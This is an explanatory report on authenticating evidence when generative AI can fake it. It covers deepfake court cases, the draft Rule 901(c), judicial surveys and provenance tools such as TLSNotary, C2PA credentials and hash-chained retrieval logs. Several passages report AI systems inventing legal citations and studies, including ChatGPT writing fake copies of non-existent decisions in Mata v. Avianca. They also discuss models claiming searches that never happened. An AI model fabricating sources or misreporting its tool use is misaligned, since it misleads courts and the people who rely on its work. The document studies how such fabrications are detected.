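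Capra suggested that evidence could come from an item's history, such as the device it originated on and whether it sits among other genuine files. His memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules quotes Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner who examines the phone or computer as well as the disputed file. A genuine photo sits in a camera roll with thousands of others, and the operating system separately records when the file appeared and which program made it. If a threatening message exists only as a screenshot, with no matching entry in the phone's message database or backups, somebody probably manufactured it. Daniel also distrusts photos that arrive by email without a chain of custody, a record of who held them. He admits that his method has a gap, because a person can photograph a fake on a screen and the phone will record a new, genuine-looking photo.

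These signs vary in strength. Messaging apps and websites often strip metadata (hidden data on when and how a file was created) from genuine pictures, so missing metadata proves little. Metadata that contradicts the proponent's story is much stronger evidence. A proponent who still has the native file, the original in the format the device saved it in, can answer a weak challenge. In DeMissie v. Ford (2026), a man suing over a scuffle with casino security in Nevada pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance footage as proof of tampering. Caesars and the Las Vegas police filed declarations that they had produced their footage in native form, Caesars added a forensic analyst's report, and the judge found no sign of alteration.

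In Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, a 2025 housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs' evidence showed strong signs of fabrication. They filed videos that appeared to show a witness, Geri Haas. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared two of them with another video of Haas and found that the accent, cadence, word choice and gestures did not match. The figure in the two videos spoke in a monotone, and its mouth did not move in time with the words. In a picture from a Ring security camera, a man in colour stood against a black-and-white background. The metadata of one video listed the camera as an iPhone 6, although the plaintiffs' account required features that Apple introduced with the iPhone 15. Kolakowski concluded that the two videos were deepfakes and dismissed the case as a sanction.

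Under draft Rule 901(c), the comparison video and the metadata would easily have satisfied the first step. The plaintiffs would then have had to prove that the videos were probably authentic, for example by calling Haas or handing over the phone, and they would surely have failed.

The other exhibits in the case are a better test of the draft. Kolakowski remained suspicious of them but wrote that she lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to investigate. Capra thinks a rule would have helped, because the parties would have had to produce the proof. That seems only partly right, because the draft requires a party to present evidence of fabrication, and a judge's suspicion would not shift the burden if the defendants had none. Proof that a party has already filed two deepfakes ought to count as evidence about its other exhibits, but neither the draft nor its note addresses this.

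Capra also said that these appeared to be among the worst deepfakes ever. A case with better fakes might have ended differently, possibly without anyone knowing.

### Fifteen judges out of 931

The main reason for waiting is a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. In January 2026 the Center asked federal trial judges whether any litigant had challenged a video, photograph or audio item as a deepfake. Of the 931 judges who responded (a 45% response rate), 15 had seen such a challenge, and ten of those had seen only one.

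The researchers could trace four of the cases. One concerned a zoomed-in clip of video already in evidence and had nothing to do with AI. In another, the expert's report came too late and the judge never reached the merits. In a third, they found no evidentiary dispute on the docket.

The fourth was United States v. Hernandez, in Texas. A grand jury indicted an innocent person based on false audiovisual evidence that an informant had given the government. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explaining why on the docket. The details came out only in January 2026, when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, cautions that nobody has established that generative AI made the material, and that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination caught it.

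Hernandez weakens any inference from the survey's low count. The docket of the innocent person's case contains no ruling on authenticity, so a count of rulings would have missed one of the most harmful fabrications the survey uncovered. The survey's question covered only challenges, and nobody challenges a fake that fools everyone. The count can also be too high, as the zoomed-in clip shows, because a challenge may be mistaken or have nothing to do with AI.

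The survey also left out much of what matters for machine-generated claims. It defined a deepfake as an image, video or audio item, so a judge who had seen a dozen forged letters would have answered no. It covered only federal judges, although Furman expects the problem to appear first in state courts, for example in family cases. Insurers and benefit agencies also decide many claims that never reach a judge. Daniel cites McLarens, a British loss adjuster, which reported a 300% rise in suspected fake documents in the first quarter of 2023. That figure should also be read with caution, since it counts suspicions and comes without a starting number. The Justice Department is surveying administrative law judges, who hear disputes over benefits such as disability payments, about fabricated evidence of every kind. Their answers could be more useful than the federal courts' count.

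Of the 905 judges who answered the question and had never faced a deepfake challenge, 745 (82%) would require the challenger to make some initial showing. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reads this as a sign that judges have largely arrived at the draft rule on their own, but the written answers fit that reading less well. About 42% of the judges who described the showing wanted some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, but 35% would accept an argument for why the item looked suspicious, which is less than the draft would require. The survey also had no question about the proponent's higher burden, which is the draft's main innovation.

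Of the judges who had never faced a challenge, 55% wanted to amend the rules, compared with five of the 15 who had. Fifteen judges are too few to conclude that experience makes judges less likely to want the rules amended.

### Can anyone tell?

A new experiment casts doubt on the draft's assumption that judges will do better than jurors because they see many cases and will learn. For their article "The Authentication Illusion", Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), the participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance overall. They were at chance for images and audio and below it for video and text.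 Legal training did not help, and participants were most confident about the kind of item they judged worst.

Participants too often accepted synthetic images and audio as genuine, and too often dismissed genuine video and text as fake. The error about text is the worrying one for the flood case, because it suggests that a reader might reject a real engineer's letter.

The experiment shows that close inspection of an exhibit is a poor way to judge its authenticity, whoever does it. Moving the decision from the jury to the judge will therefore achieve little unless the judge relies on the item's history instead of her own inspection. The experiment does not show that courts will get authenticity wrong more than half the time. The below-chance score depends heavily on which 28 items the researchers chose, and more obvious fakes would have produced a higher one. People at a trial also have more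 than the item itself to consider, including witnesses and the file's history.

Detection software may not fill the gap. At the committee's October 2026 meeting, OpenAI warned that courts may have no reliable way to spot AI fakes, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Meta also warned that deepfakes could cause difficulty for the courts. Companies that build these generators have little reason to exaggerate how well their products deceive courts, so OpenAI's warning is somewhat credible. It is also consistent with Daniel's account of detection tools, which do well on laboratory data and much worse on files that people have compressed and reposted.

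### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes also help people who want to discredit genuine evidence. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can call a real recording fake and hope to be believed. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend.

The committee's answer is mostly in the draft note. A judge can use Rule 403 to exclude a general demonstration that fakes are easy to make. In United States v. Peterson (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. Judges can also control what lawyers say in argument. In Lee v. City of Troy (2021), a federal judge in New York set aside a judgment for the defence after the defence lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

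Courts without such guidance have reached different results. In State v. Amyda (2026), an Iowa appeal court rejected a defendant's unsupported claim that a video of sexual abuse was a deepfake, though he had been able to argue the point to the jury. New York's highest court made videos harder to authenticate in Matter of M.S. (2026), a family case in which videos appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The furniture in the videos matched the real room, but the court held, four to three, that the match did not authenticate them because fabricated videos often include real details. The majority also pointed to the technical skill of a person who had held the videos. In dissent, Judge Singas objected that the court was requiring an expert to rebut a baseless accusation, and she cited the federal draft as the better approach.

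The majority was right about furniture, but skill and access show only that somebody could have made a fake, which would probably not be enough to shift the burden under the federal draft. Capra regards the case as evidence that courts need a rule. It is stronger evidence than the survey because the court had to choose a standard and its members divided sharply.

The draft note's remedies apply to lawyers, but jurors may bring their own suspicions. Participants in Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's study wrongly dismissed genuine videos in a classification task, even though no defence lawyer was urging them to doubt. This is also a problem for Ed Cheng's argument that no new rule is needed. Cheng, a law professor, expects jurors to trust recordings less as fakes spread and to rely instead on the witness who presents them. Jurors may well become more suspicious, but the experiment suggests that they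 will often suspect the wrong items, and excluding a few fakes under Rule 901(c) would not prevent that.

### Other proposals and other places

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a computer scientist and lawyer, proposed an earlier Rule 901(c). Their original version required the opponent to prove that an electronic item was more likely than not fabricated or altered. If the opponent succeeded, the proponent could still have the item admitted by showing that its value as evidence outweighed its prejudicial effect. EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* reports that Capra did not like the proposal. It required more of the opponent than the committee's draft did, although the opponent often has no access to the original device. It also required the judge to weigh the value of a recording already found to be probably fake, which is odd because such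 a recording can prove very little.

Delfino went further in the other direction, proposing that judges rather than juries decide whether evidence is authentic, as Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* reports. She said that the committee had dismissed the idea "out of hand". Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's results support her premise that jurors can't detect deepfakes, but undercut her solution, because legal training made no difference.

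The three researchers would keep the committee's higher burden for proponents but make it easier to trigger. An opponent would need only a "specific, articulable basis" for believing that AI had generated or materially altered the item. Judges would then routinely consider technical screening, the item's provenance, its chain of custody and expert help, without treating any one tool as decisive. This seems the best of the proposals for someone like the homeowner. She could point out that the letter has no file number and that the engineer's firm has no record of it, without first paying an expert. However, more proponents would have to defend genuine documents.

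A 2025 Louisiana statute requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. Lawyers are no better than anyone else at spotting a fake by eye, but they can request the original file from a client and ask how the client got it. A group led by the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute has given judges similar questions to ask: where the item came from, who had access to it, whether anybody altered it, and what corroborates it.

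Lawyers in Canada expect more deepfakes and more claims that real evidence is fake (Mach, 2026, *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules*). Ontario's draft civil rules on disclosing AI systems and their inputs help little with either, because a party can disclose these only if it admits to using AI. The Canadian Judicial Council published guidance for judges in October 2026 that covers both risks. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that the guidance is not binding and creates no new law. The guidance advises judges to decide a claim of fakery on the rest of the evidence, without accepting it just because the technology exists or dismissing it without consideration.

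The guidance cites R. v. Medow (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage. The case supports the US Justice Department's view that judges can reject bare accusations without a new rule. Because the accusation in Medow was unsupported, the case doesn't show what a judge should do when an opponent has evidence of fabrication.

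## Showing that the cited source exists and is genuine

A forged engineer's letter does exist, but language models also cite cases, studies and web pages that nobody wrote. Someone therefore has to check that the two county pages exist before anyone considers whether they are genuine.

### Sources that do not exist

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis, keeps a database of court decisions about material that generative AI made up, mostly citations to non-existent cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported on 23 November 2026 that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases. He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. He is probably right, but decisions come weeks or months after the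 filings they criticise, and the fourth-quarter figure covers little more than half the quarter.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't show how many invented citations reach courts. It includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, apart from a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. It therefore misses invented citations that no judge noticed, just as the Federal Judicial Center's survey missed undetected deepfakes.

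The British count is smaller, with 100 suspected and confirmed cases listed in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). Many involve people without lawyers, but a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent, according to a November 2026 Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

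Invented sources have also appeared in government policy documents. In May 2025 the White House published a report on children's health by the Make America Healthy Again Commission, which Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. chaired. The news site NOTUS found that at least seven of the studies it cited did not exist. One reference named Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, as the author of a paper on adolescent anxiety that she said she had not written. Some links also contained a tag that OpenAI's software adds to references. The White House blamed formatting and corrected the report.

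The consulting firm Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their welfare obligations. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that the review cited a non-existent book by a law professor at his university. The review also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025, disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o tool, and agreed to repay part of its fee.

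### What a quick check catches

Looking up a reference takes a minute or two and catches most invented sources. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". This check is still necessary when an assistant searches a real legal database. The library cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, though the study also counted real sources that did not support the answer.

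The check has to cover the whole reference. Keyes is a real epidemiologist and the Federal Court judgment exists, so a reader who confirmed only those facts would have missed both fabrications. Checking a quotation also requires searching for it in the document's text.

The check also has to be independent of the system that supplied the reference. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), New York lawyers cited at least six non-existent decisions from ChatGPT. When the judge and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. A search hit is not enough to show that a case exists, because searching for one of the fake cases by name now turns up the judge's real opinion about them.

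A failed lookup can mislead too, because counties reorganise their websites and delete old notices. In the flood case, a dead link in November would be weak evidence that the page never existed in April. A working link would show only that a page exists at that address now, not what it contained when the assistant fetched it.

### Why a saved web page proves little

Suppose the assistant's software saved both county pages on 14 April. Anyone with access to the insurer's files could have edited the copies since, and the encryption protecting the connection would not expose an edit.

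The connection uses TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the "s" in "https". The connection starts with a handshake, in which the county's server presents a certificate, proves that it holds the matching private key, and agrees on secret session keys with the assistant's computer. The server then sends the page in pieces, using the session keys to encrypt each piece and protect it against alteration on the way.

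This protection convinces whoever runs the assistant's computer, because only her machine and the server have the keys and hers did not write the page, but it can't convince a judge. Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019) explain in *DECO* that the client holds the same keys as the server, so it could write any page it liked and produce a valid record of having received it. The server uses its private key only in the handshake and never signs the page.

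TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares a session run alone to a screenshot, and adds that this can't be fixed afterwards because a witness has to take part during the session.

A court might still admit the saved pages, because Rule 901(a) requires little and an engineer from the supplier could testify about how the software stores what it fetches. The weakness would matter if the owner had evidence of tampering, or if the judge applied a higher standard like the one in draft Rule 901(c). The insurer would then want evidence from someone with no stake in the case.

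### A copy in a public archive

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, has saved public web pages since 1996 and shows them through its Wayback Machine. The address of each saved copy contains the date and time of capture. To use a copy in court, a party can request a standard affidavit, in which an employee explains how the Archive collects pages and attaches printouts of the saved pages. This costs a few hundred dollars, far less than hiring an expert.

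American courts generally accept archived web pages if someone who knows how the Internet Archive works vouches for them. In United States v. Gasperini (2018), the Archive's office manager explained how it captures pages and compared the Wayback Machine screenshots with its own copies. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and neighbouring states, upheld the use of the screenshots. The same court had upheld the exclusion of archived pages in Novak v. Tucows (2009), where no such witness testified.

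In Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring (2022), the Fifth Circuit held that a trial judge should not have taken judicial notice of an archived page, because the accuracy of a private archive can reasonably be questioned. Some trial judges elsewhere do take judicial notice of archived pages, but a party that can buy an affidavit authenticating the page has little reason to risk relying on that.

An archived copy would work well for the county page that announces the date. The page is plain text, and the Archive has no stake in a dispute about one house. If the Archive had saved the page with the same sentence on 2 March and 30 May, a jury could reasonably infer that the sentence was there on 14 April. The inference could still be wrong, since the county could have changed the page and changed it back.

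The map page is harder to authenticate. According to the Archive's affidavit, the date of a saved page applies to the page's own file, and the images in it may have been saved on other days. An archived page could therefore show May's text around a map saved in January. Many counties also generate their maps when a visitor types an address, and the Archive usually can't capture those.

The Archive lets anyone request an immediate capture, so the supplier could improve the evidence at almost no cost by having the assistant's software request one each time it cites a public page. The capture would not prove what the assistant received, because the Archive would fetch its own copy a few seconds later. But the owner would have trouble arguing that the county had sent two different pages within a minute.

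### A witness inside the session

A notarised web session goes further, because a third party takes part in the very connection that delivered the page. TLSNotary, the oldest of these systems, dates from 2013. Its founders, as TLSNotary (2025) recounts, wanted a tool that would help free Bitcoin from "the harassment of the banks". The flood assistant could use it as follows:

1. The assistant's software opens a connection to the county's website together with the notary, a separate organisation's computer. Each has only a share of the session keys, so the assistant can't produce a valid record alone.
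2. The two computers combine their shares through multi-party computation, a technique for calculating a joint result without revealing each side's secret. The notary never sees the page. The county's server sees an ordinary connection and needs no changes, according to TLSNotary.
3. The assistant's software commits to the data it received, which means that it fixes the content in a form it can't alter later.
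4. The notary signs a statement that it took part in a genuine session with that server, and includes the commitment.
5. At trial, the insurer reveals the page, and anyone can check it against the notary's statement.

The mathematics shows that the revealed page matches the session, but not that the session took place, because a dishonest notary could have invented one with the insurer's help. Anyone who relies on the signed statement "must absolutely trust the Notary", as *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) puts it. The owner could have avoided having to trust one by acting as the notary herself, but in April she didn't know there was a search to witness. So the insurer should use a notary it doesn't own or pay much, or better, several independent ones whose statements have to agree.

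The delay is small. In tests of DECO, a system Zhang and colleagues designed for the same purpose, the three-way handshake took 2.85 seconds over a wide-area network and the query took another 2.52 seconds. Some applications needed a further 3 to 13 seconds to prove a fact about the page without revealing the rest.

DECO also addresses quotation out of context. Someone who reveals only part of a page could take "zone AE" from the row for the neighbour's house. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the software to prove where in the page's structure the words appear. The insurer can more simply reveal the whole page, because the county has already published it.

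These tools are still immature. PSE, the Ethereum-linked group that develops TLSNotary, scheduled version 1.0 for the second half of 2026 and has paused its work on TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol. IPTF, an Ethereum project that reviews such tools, warned in April 2026 that existing systems support only TLS 1.2 or a limited part of TLS 1.3. The insurer's notary would therefore depend on the county's server still accepting an older version of TLS. PSE is also working on a simpler, faster mode in which the notary relays the traffic, but it requires more trust.

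*VET Your Agent* (2025) applies notarised sessions to AI agents, so that an outsider can verify an agent's exchanges with a web service. This is closer to the flood case than the financial uses are, because software already makes the connection and could call the notary every time. The date page would need one short session. The map page might need several, because the map often comes from a mapping company's server. A notarised session with the county would then prove only that the page around the map was genuine.

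### Pages that the publisher signs

The county could make most of this unnecessary by digitally signing its own pages with a key that only it holds. The signature would convince anyone, because a reader can check it but can't produce one. PDF files have supported such signatures since 2000, and the US Government Publishing Office already signs the PDF versions of federal laws. Many states also let licensed engineers seal their reports electronically, which would help with the engineer's letter, where a web archive or a notarised session is no use.

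The insurer can't make the county do it. Zhang and colleagues designed DECO to work with ordinary servers because changing websites costs a lot and lets each publisher decide what its users can prove. A county with a small web team has little reason to start, because it can already issue a certified paper copy of a map to anyone who asks.

The supplier would also have to keep the original file, because the signature covers all of it and not just the passages that the model worked from. The signature stays valid after the county issues a correction, so an old notice with the wrong year would pass every check, and the owner would have to find the correction herself.

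### Content Credentials

The most ambitious scheme for signing files comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Its specification defines Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's history that travels with it. C2PA (2026) reports more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications.

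The record, called a manifest, consists of assertions, a claim and a signature (C2PA, 2025). Assertions are the signer's statements about the file, such as that someone created or edited it. One required assertion ties the manifest to the file with a hash or similar fingerprint. The claim links the assertions to the signer, and the signature makes any later change to the manifest detectable. A validator program then checks that nobody has altered the manifest or the file, and that the signer's certificate comes from an authority on the C2PA's trust list.

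A valid result means that a known signer made these statements about this file. It doesn't mean that the statements are true, as the C2PA itself emphasises. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) likewise say in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. Microsoft co-founded the C2PA, so this is a concession by one of its main supporters.

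#### Text and web pages

Content Credentials began with pictures and video, and support for text has developed more slowly. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the secure metadata worked only for limited kinds of text, such as Office documents and PDF files. Version 2.4 of the specification, published in April 2026, defines three methods for text. Plain text carries the manifest in invisible characters, source code carries it in a comment, and a web page carries it, or a link to it, in the hidden section at the top of its code. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* implements these methods.

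In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the scheme breaks the standard's rules for invisible characters, though they concede that it is unlikely to interfere with searching. The county could avoid this problem by using the web page method, but software tends to discard the hidden section when it extracts a page's text for a language model.

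#### Not yet an ISO standard

The C2PA has sought approval from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* described the text as a fast-track draft, one favourable vote from publication. However, DIN's *Authenticity of information*, the German standards body's entry, now lists it as a committee draft, an earlier stage, so it appears to have moved backwards. A companion draft for PDF files finished a comment round in August 2025, according to ISS's *Authenticity of information*, the Serbian standards body's entry.

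ISO approval wouldn't decide whether a court admits a credential, though it could help a proponent meet a Daubert challenge.

#### How credentials fail

Credentials, like other metadata, often disappear when social media platforms resize pictures. The C2PA's answer is to keep a copy of the manifest elsewhere and find it through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the content. Young and colleagues don't consider fingerprints good enough for high-confidence results. The owner would gain nothing by pointing out that the county's pages have no credentials.

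The more serious failures involve credentials that are present but wrong. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that the specification fails to meet its own security goals. They describe how a researcher, Adam Horshack, used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-made image as if it were a photograph. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the image's signature as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional. In court, opposing experts could run approved tools on the same file and reach opposite conclusions.

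Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced the trusted timestamp on a signed image without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. They changed the GPS location, which the format does not protect, in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and the validator displayed the false location. Both findings matter to insurers, whose disputes often depend on when and where somebody took a picture.

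Credentials can also fail as they age. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Expired certificates are one cause of such failures. One remedy, described in the C2PA's 2025 paper, is to add a trusted timestamp before the certificate expires. But someone has to remember to do this, and a lawsuit can easily continue after the certificate has expired.

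Attackers can also use the system to discredit genuine material, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack. For example, someone could make a trivial change to the real county map with an AI editor that signs its output, then circulate the result as proof that the map is synthetic.

The C2PA says its conformance programme certifies that products check credentials correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that certification relies largely on manufacturers' own reports, with no examination of the source code. Their specific demonstrations are more persuasive than either side's general description. They credit version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro with adopting some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. They advise against relying on the system for legal evidence yet.

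That advice seems right if the credential is the only proof. If the county had signed its date page, a judge would still have good reason to find the page authentic under Rule 901(a), because someone is unlikely to have stolen or misused the county's key to sign a routine notice about a flood map. The insurer would need to have saved the original file in April, and its expert should check the certificate's status independently of the validator's report. If the page loaded the map as a separate image, the map would need its own credentials.

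## Signed records of what the system retrieved and wrote

An archived copy or a notarised session can establish what the county's website contained on 14 April. The insurer still needs the retrieval log to prove that the assistant fetched those pages before it wrote its sentence, and that nobody has changed the record since. In the flood case, the supplier's software writes the log while the assistant works, and the insurer keeps a copy.

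### What a retrieval log should contain

A good log lets someone who was not there follow the run from the question to the answer. For the flood report, it should contain:

- the handler's question as she typed it, and every search query the software made from it;
- the time of each step;
- the address of each page the software requested, including pages that failed to load;
- each document as received, with its hash;
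- the passages that the software put before the model, whether or not the answer cites them;
- the full prompt, including any standing instructions from the supplier;
- the exact version of the model and its settings, such as temperature, which controls how much chance affects the wording;
- the answer as the model produced it;
- any change that a person made afterwards, with the earlier wording and the person's name.

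A log needs the saved document as well as its hash. With only the hash of the county's notice, someone could verify a copy kept elsewhere but couldn't reconstruct the notice. The hash also has to cover the file exactly as it arrived. Many sites insert the time or a visitor number into each page, so two genuine copies fetched a minute apart can have different hashes.

The passages need their own entry in the record because the software may fetch the county's notice but cut the sentence with the date, in which case the model must have got the date elsewhere.

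Commercial tools already record part of this list. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of controls that apply while a model is running, covers four large vendors, including Amazon, OpenAI and Google, whose tools can log the retrieved documents, the content passed to the model and the citations it wrote. None gives the retrieved documents any cryptographic protection. A research tool, *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026), comes closer to recording the full list. It identifies each request to a model by a hash of exactly what the software sent, stores the response with it, and links the events from the first search to the final answer. Its developers built it to diagnose failures, but the same records would serve the insurer.

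So the insurer could probably get a usable log today, but it would be harder to persuade the owner that the log she receives in November is the one from April.

### Linking the entries

The usual way to make changes to a log detectable is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Hashing each entry separately achieves little, because anyone who changes an entry can also replace its hash. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple hash chain. Each line of the log file records one event, with an identifier, a time, the details, the previous entry's hash and the entry's own hash, which the software computes from the event and the previous hash. The first entry has the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. A checking program recomputes the hashes in order and reports the position of the first mismatch.

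If somebody at the insurer changes the third entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the fourth. But the insurer could recompute the fourth entry and every later one in a fraction of a second. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a chained evidence record for AI-assisted and data-transformation work, acknowledges that whoever controls the storage could rebuild the whole chain this way. The chain can reveal such a rebuild only if somebody else already holds one of its later hashes.

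A chain also doesn't protect its last entry, because no later entry contains that entry's hash. In the flood log, the last entry may well be the answer. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026, *Agent Flight Recorder*) edited a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions, and the chain revealed every edit except the one to the final entry.

### Signing and timestamping

If the supplier digitally signs the latest hash, the insurer can't rebuild the chain undetected, because it can't forge the supplier's signature on the new hash. One signature covers every earlier entry, since the latest hash depends on all of them. The owner can check the signature with the supplier's public key.

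Some receipts described as signed don't give an outsider this assurance. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes that the software running an agent's tools issue a receipt for each call. The receipt contains the time, the number of results, hashes of the input and output, and a code made with a secret key. The model has no access to the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a search that never took place. In 1,800 constructed scenarios, two-thirds of them with planted errors, the system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. Checking a response took under 15 milliseconds.

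Basu's receipts would be useful if the flood assistant took its date from training data and attached the county's address, because no receipt would exist for the page. But the same secret key both makes and checks the codes, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. The receipts therefore protect an operator against its own model, but they don't protect the homeowner against the operator.

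A digital signature does not settle when somebody made it, since the supplier sets its own clock. A trusted timestamp brings in an outside clock. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, define the usual format, known as RFC 3161:

1. The supplier's software computes the latest hash of the log and sends it to a Time Stamping Authority, an organisation that runs a reliable clock. The authority receives only the hash, so it learns nothing about the claim.
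2. The authority adds the time, signs the hash and the time together, and sends back the result, called a token.
3. At trial, the owner's expert hashes the log again, compares the result with the hash in the token, and checks the authority's signature.

The token proves that the log existed in this form by that time, but not that the events in the log happened when it says they did. If the supplier wrote up the April search in June and had it timestamped then, the token would be genuine but dated June. The owner should ask about the delay, because by June the insurer would know which date it needed. Timestamps cost very little, so a supplier has no good excuse for not getting one on the day.

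### A tree of four entries

To check one entry in a chain against the latest signed hash, the owner needs at least a hash for every later entry. If the supplier has many customers, the log may contain a million entries about other people. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof much shorter.

Suppose the log of the flood search has four entries: the question and the search queries (1), the map page (2), the page with the date (3), and the prompt with the answer (4). Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give rules for building the tree that come to this, where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to":

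- h1 = H(0 ‖ entry 1), h2 = H(0 ‖ entry 2), h3 = H(0 ‖ entry 3), h4 = H(0 ‖ entry 4)
- left = H(1 ‖ h1 ‖ h2)
- right = H(1 ‖ h3 ‖ h4)
- root = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The 0 marks an input as an entry and the 1 marks it as a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. The root is a single hash that depends on all four entries. The supplier publishes it on 14 April.

Suppose the county's page gave the date as 12 May 2026, the assistant wrongly wrote 2024, and somebody at the insurer later changed the saved page to agree with the answer. That changes entry 3, and therefore h3, "right" and the root. When the owner's expert recomputes the root from the log he receives, it doesn't match the published one. If he has only the published root, he knows that something changed but not what. If he also has the original "left" and "right", he can see that the left half is unchanged and look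 for the change in entries 3 and 4.

The supplier can also prove that entry 3 belongs to the log without showing anyone the other entries. It hands over entry 3 with two hashes, h4 and "left". The expert computes h3 from the entry, joins it to h4 to get "right", then joins "left" to "right" and checks that the result matches the log's root. A forger would need a different entry that leads to the same root, and nobody knows how to find one with SHA-256, the usual hash function.

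Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of four entries needs two hashes, a log of eight needs three, and a log of 2^20 entries, a little over a million, needs 20. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof for the million-entry log is 640 bytes. The expert would need about half a million hashes, or roughly 17 megabytes, to check an entry halfway along a chain of the same length.

The supplier can also use the tree to prove that the log has only grown. If the owner has Monday's root and the supplier publishes a new one on Friday, a consistency proof shows that all of Monday's entries are still in the log, unchanged and in the same order. According to Laurie and colleagues, the proof needs at most one hash more than the base-2 logarithm of the log's size, rounded up, which is 21 hashes for a million entries.

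### Transparency logs

A published root protects the owner only if she and the supplier can later agree on what that root was. A transparency log is a public, append-only record built for this purpose, and the largest working example is unrelated to AI.

If a company issues a website's certificate to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. Certificate Transparency requires issuers to record certificates in public hash-tree logs, which return signed timestamps. The logs do not stop a wrongful certificate, but a bank that monitors them can spot a certificate for its site that it never requested.

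This works because the bank knows which certificates it requested. A homeowner doesn't know what an insurer's software retrieved, so she could read a false retrieval entry in a public transparency log and notice nothing wrong. The log would still be useful because it would show her whether anyone had changed the entry.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to any signed statement, though it addresses software supply chains first. A group known as SCITT developed the design, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published it in June 2026. The issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its own published rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. Anyone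 who knows the service's public key can check the receipt later without contacting the service. An issuer can register a hash in place of sensitive content, so the supplier could register each day's root without revealing any customer's questions.

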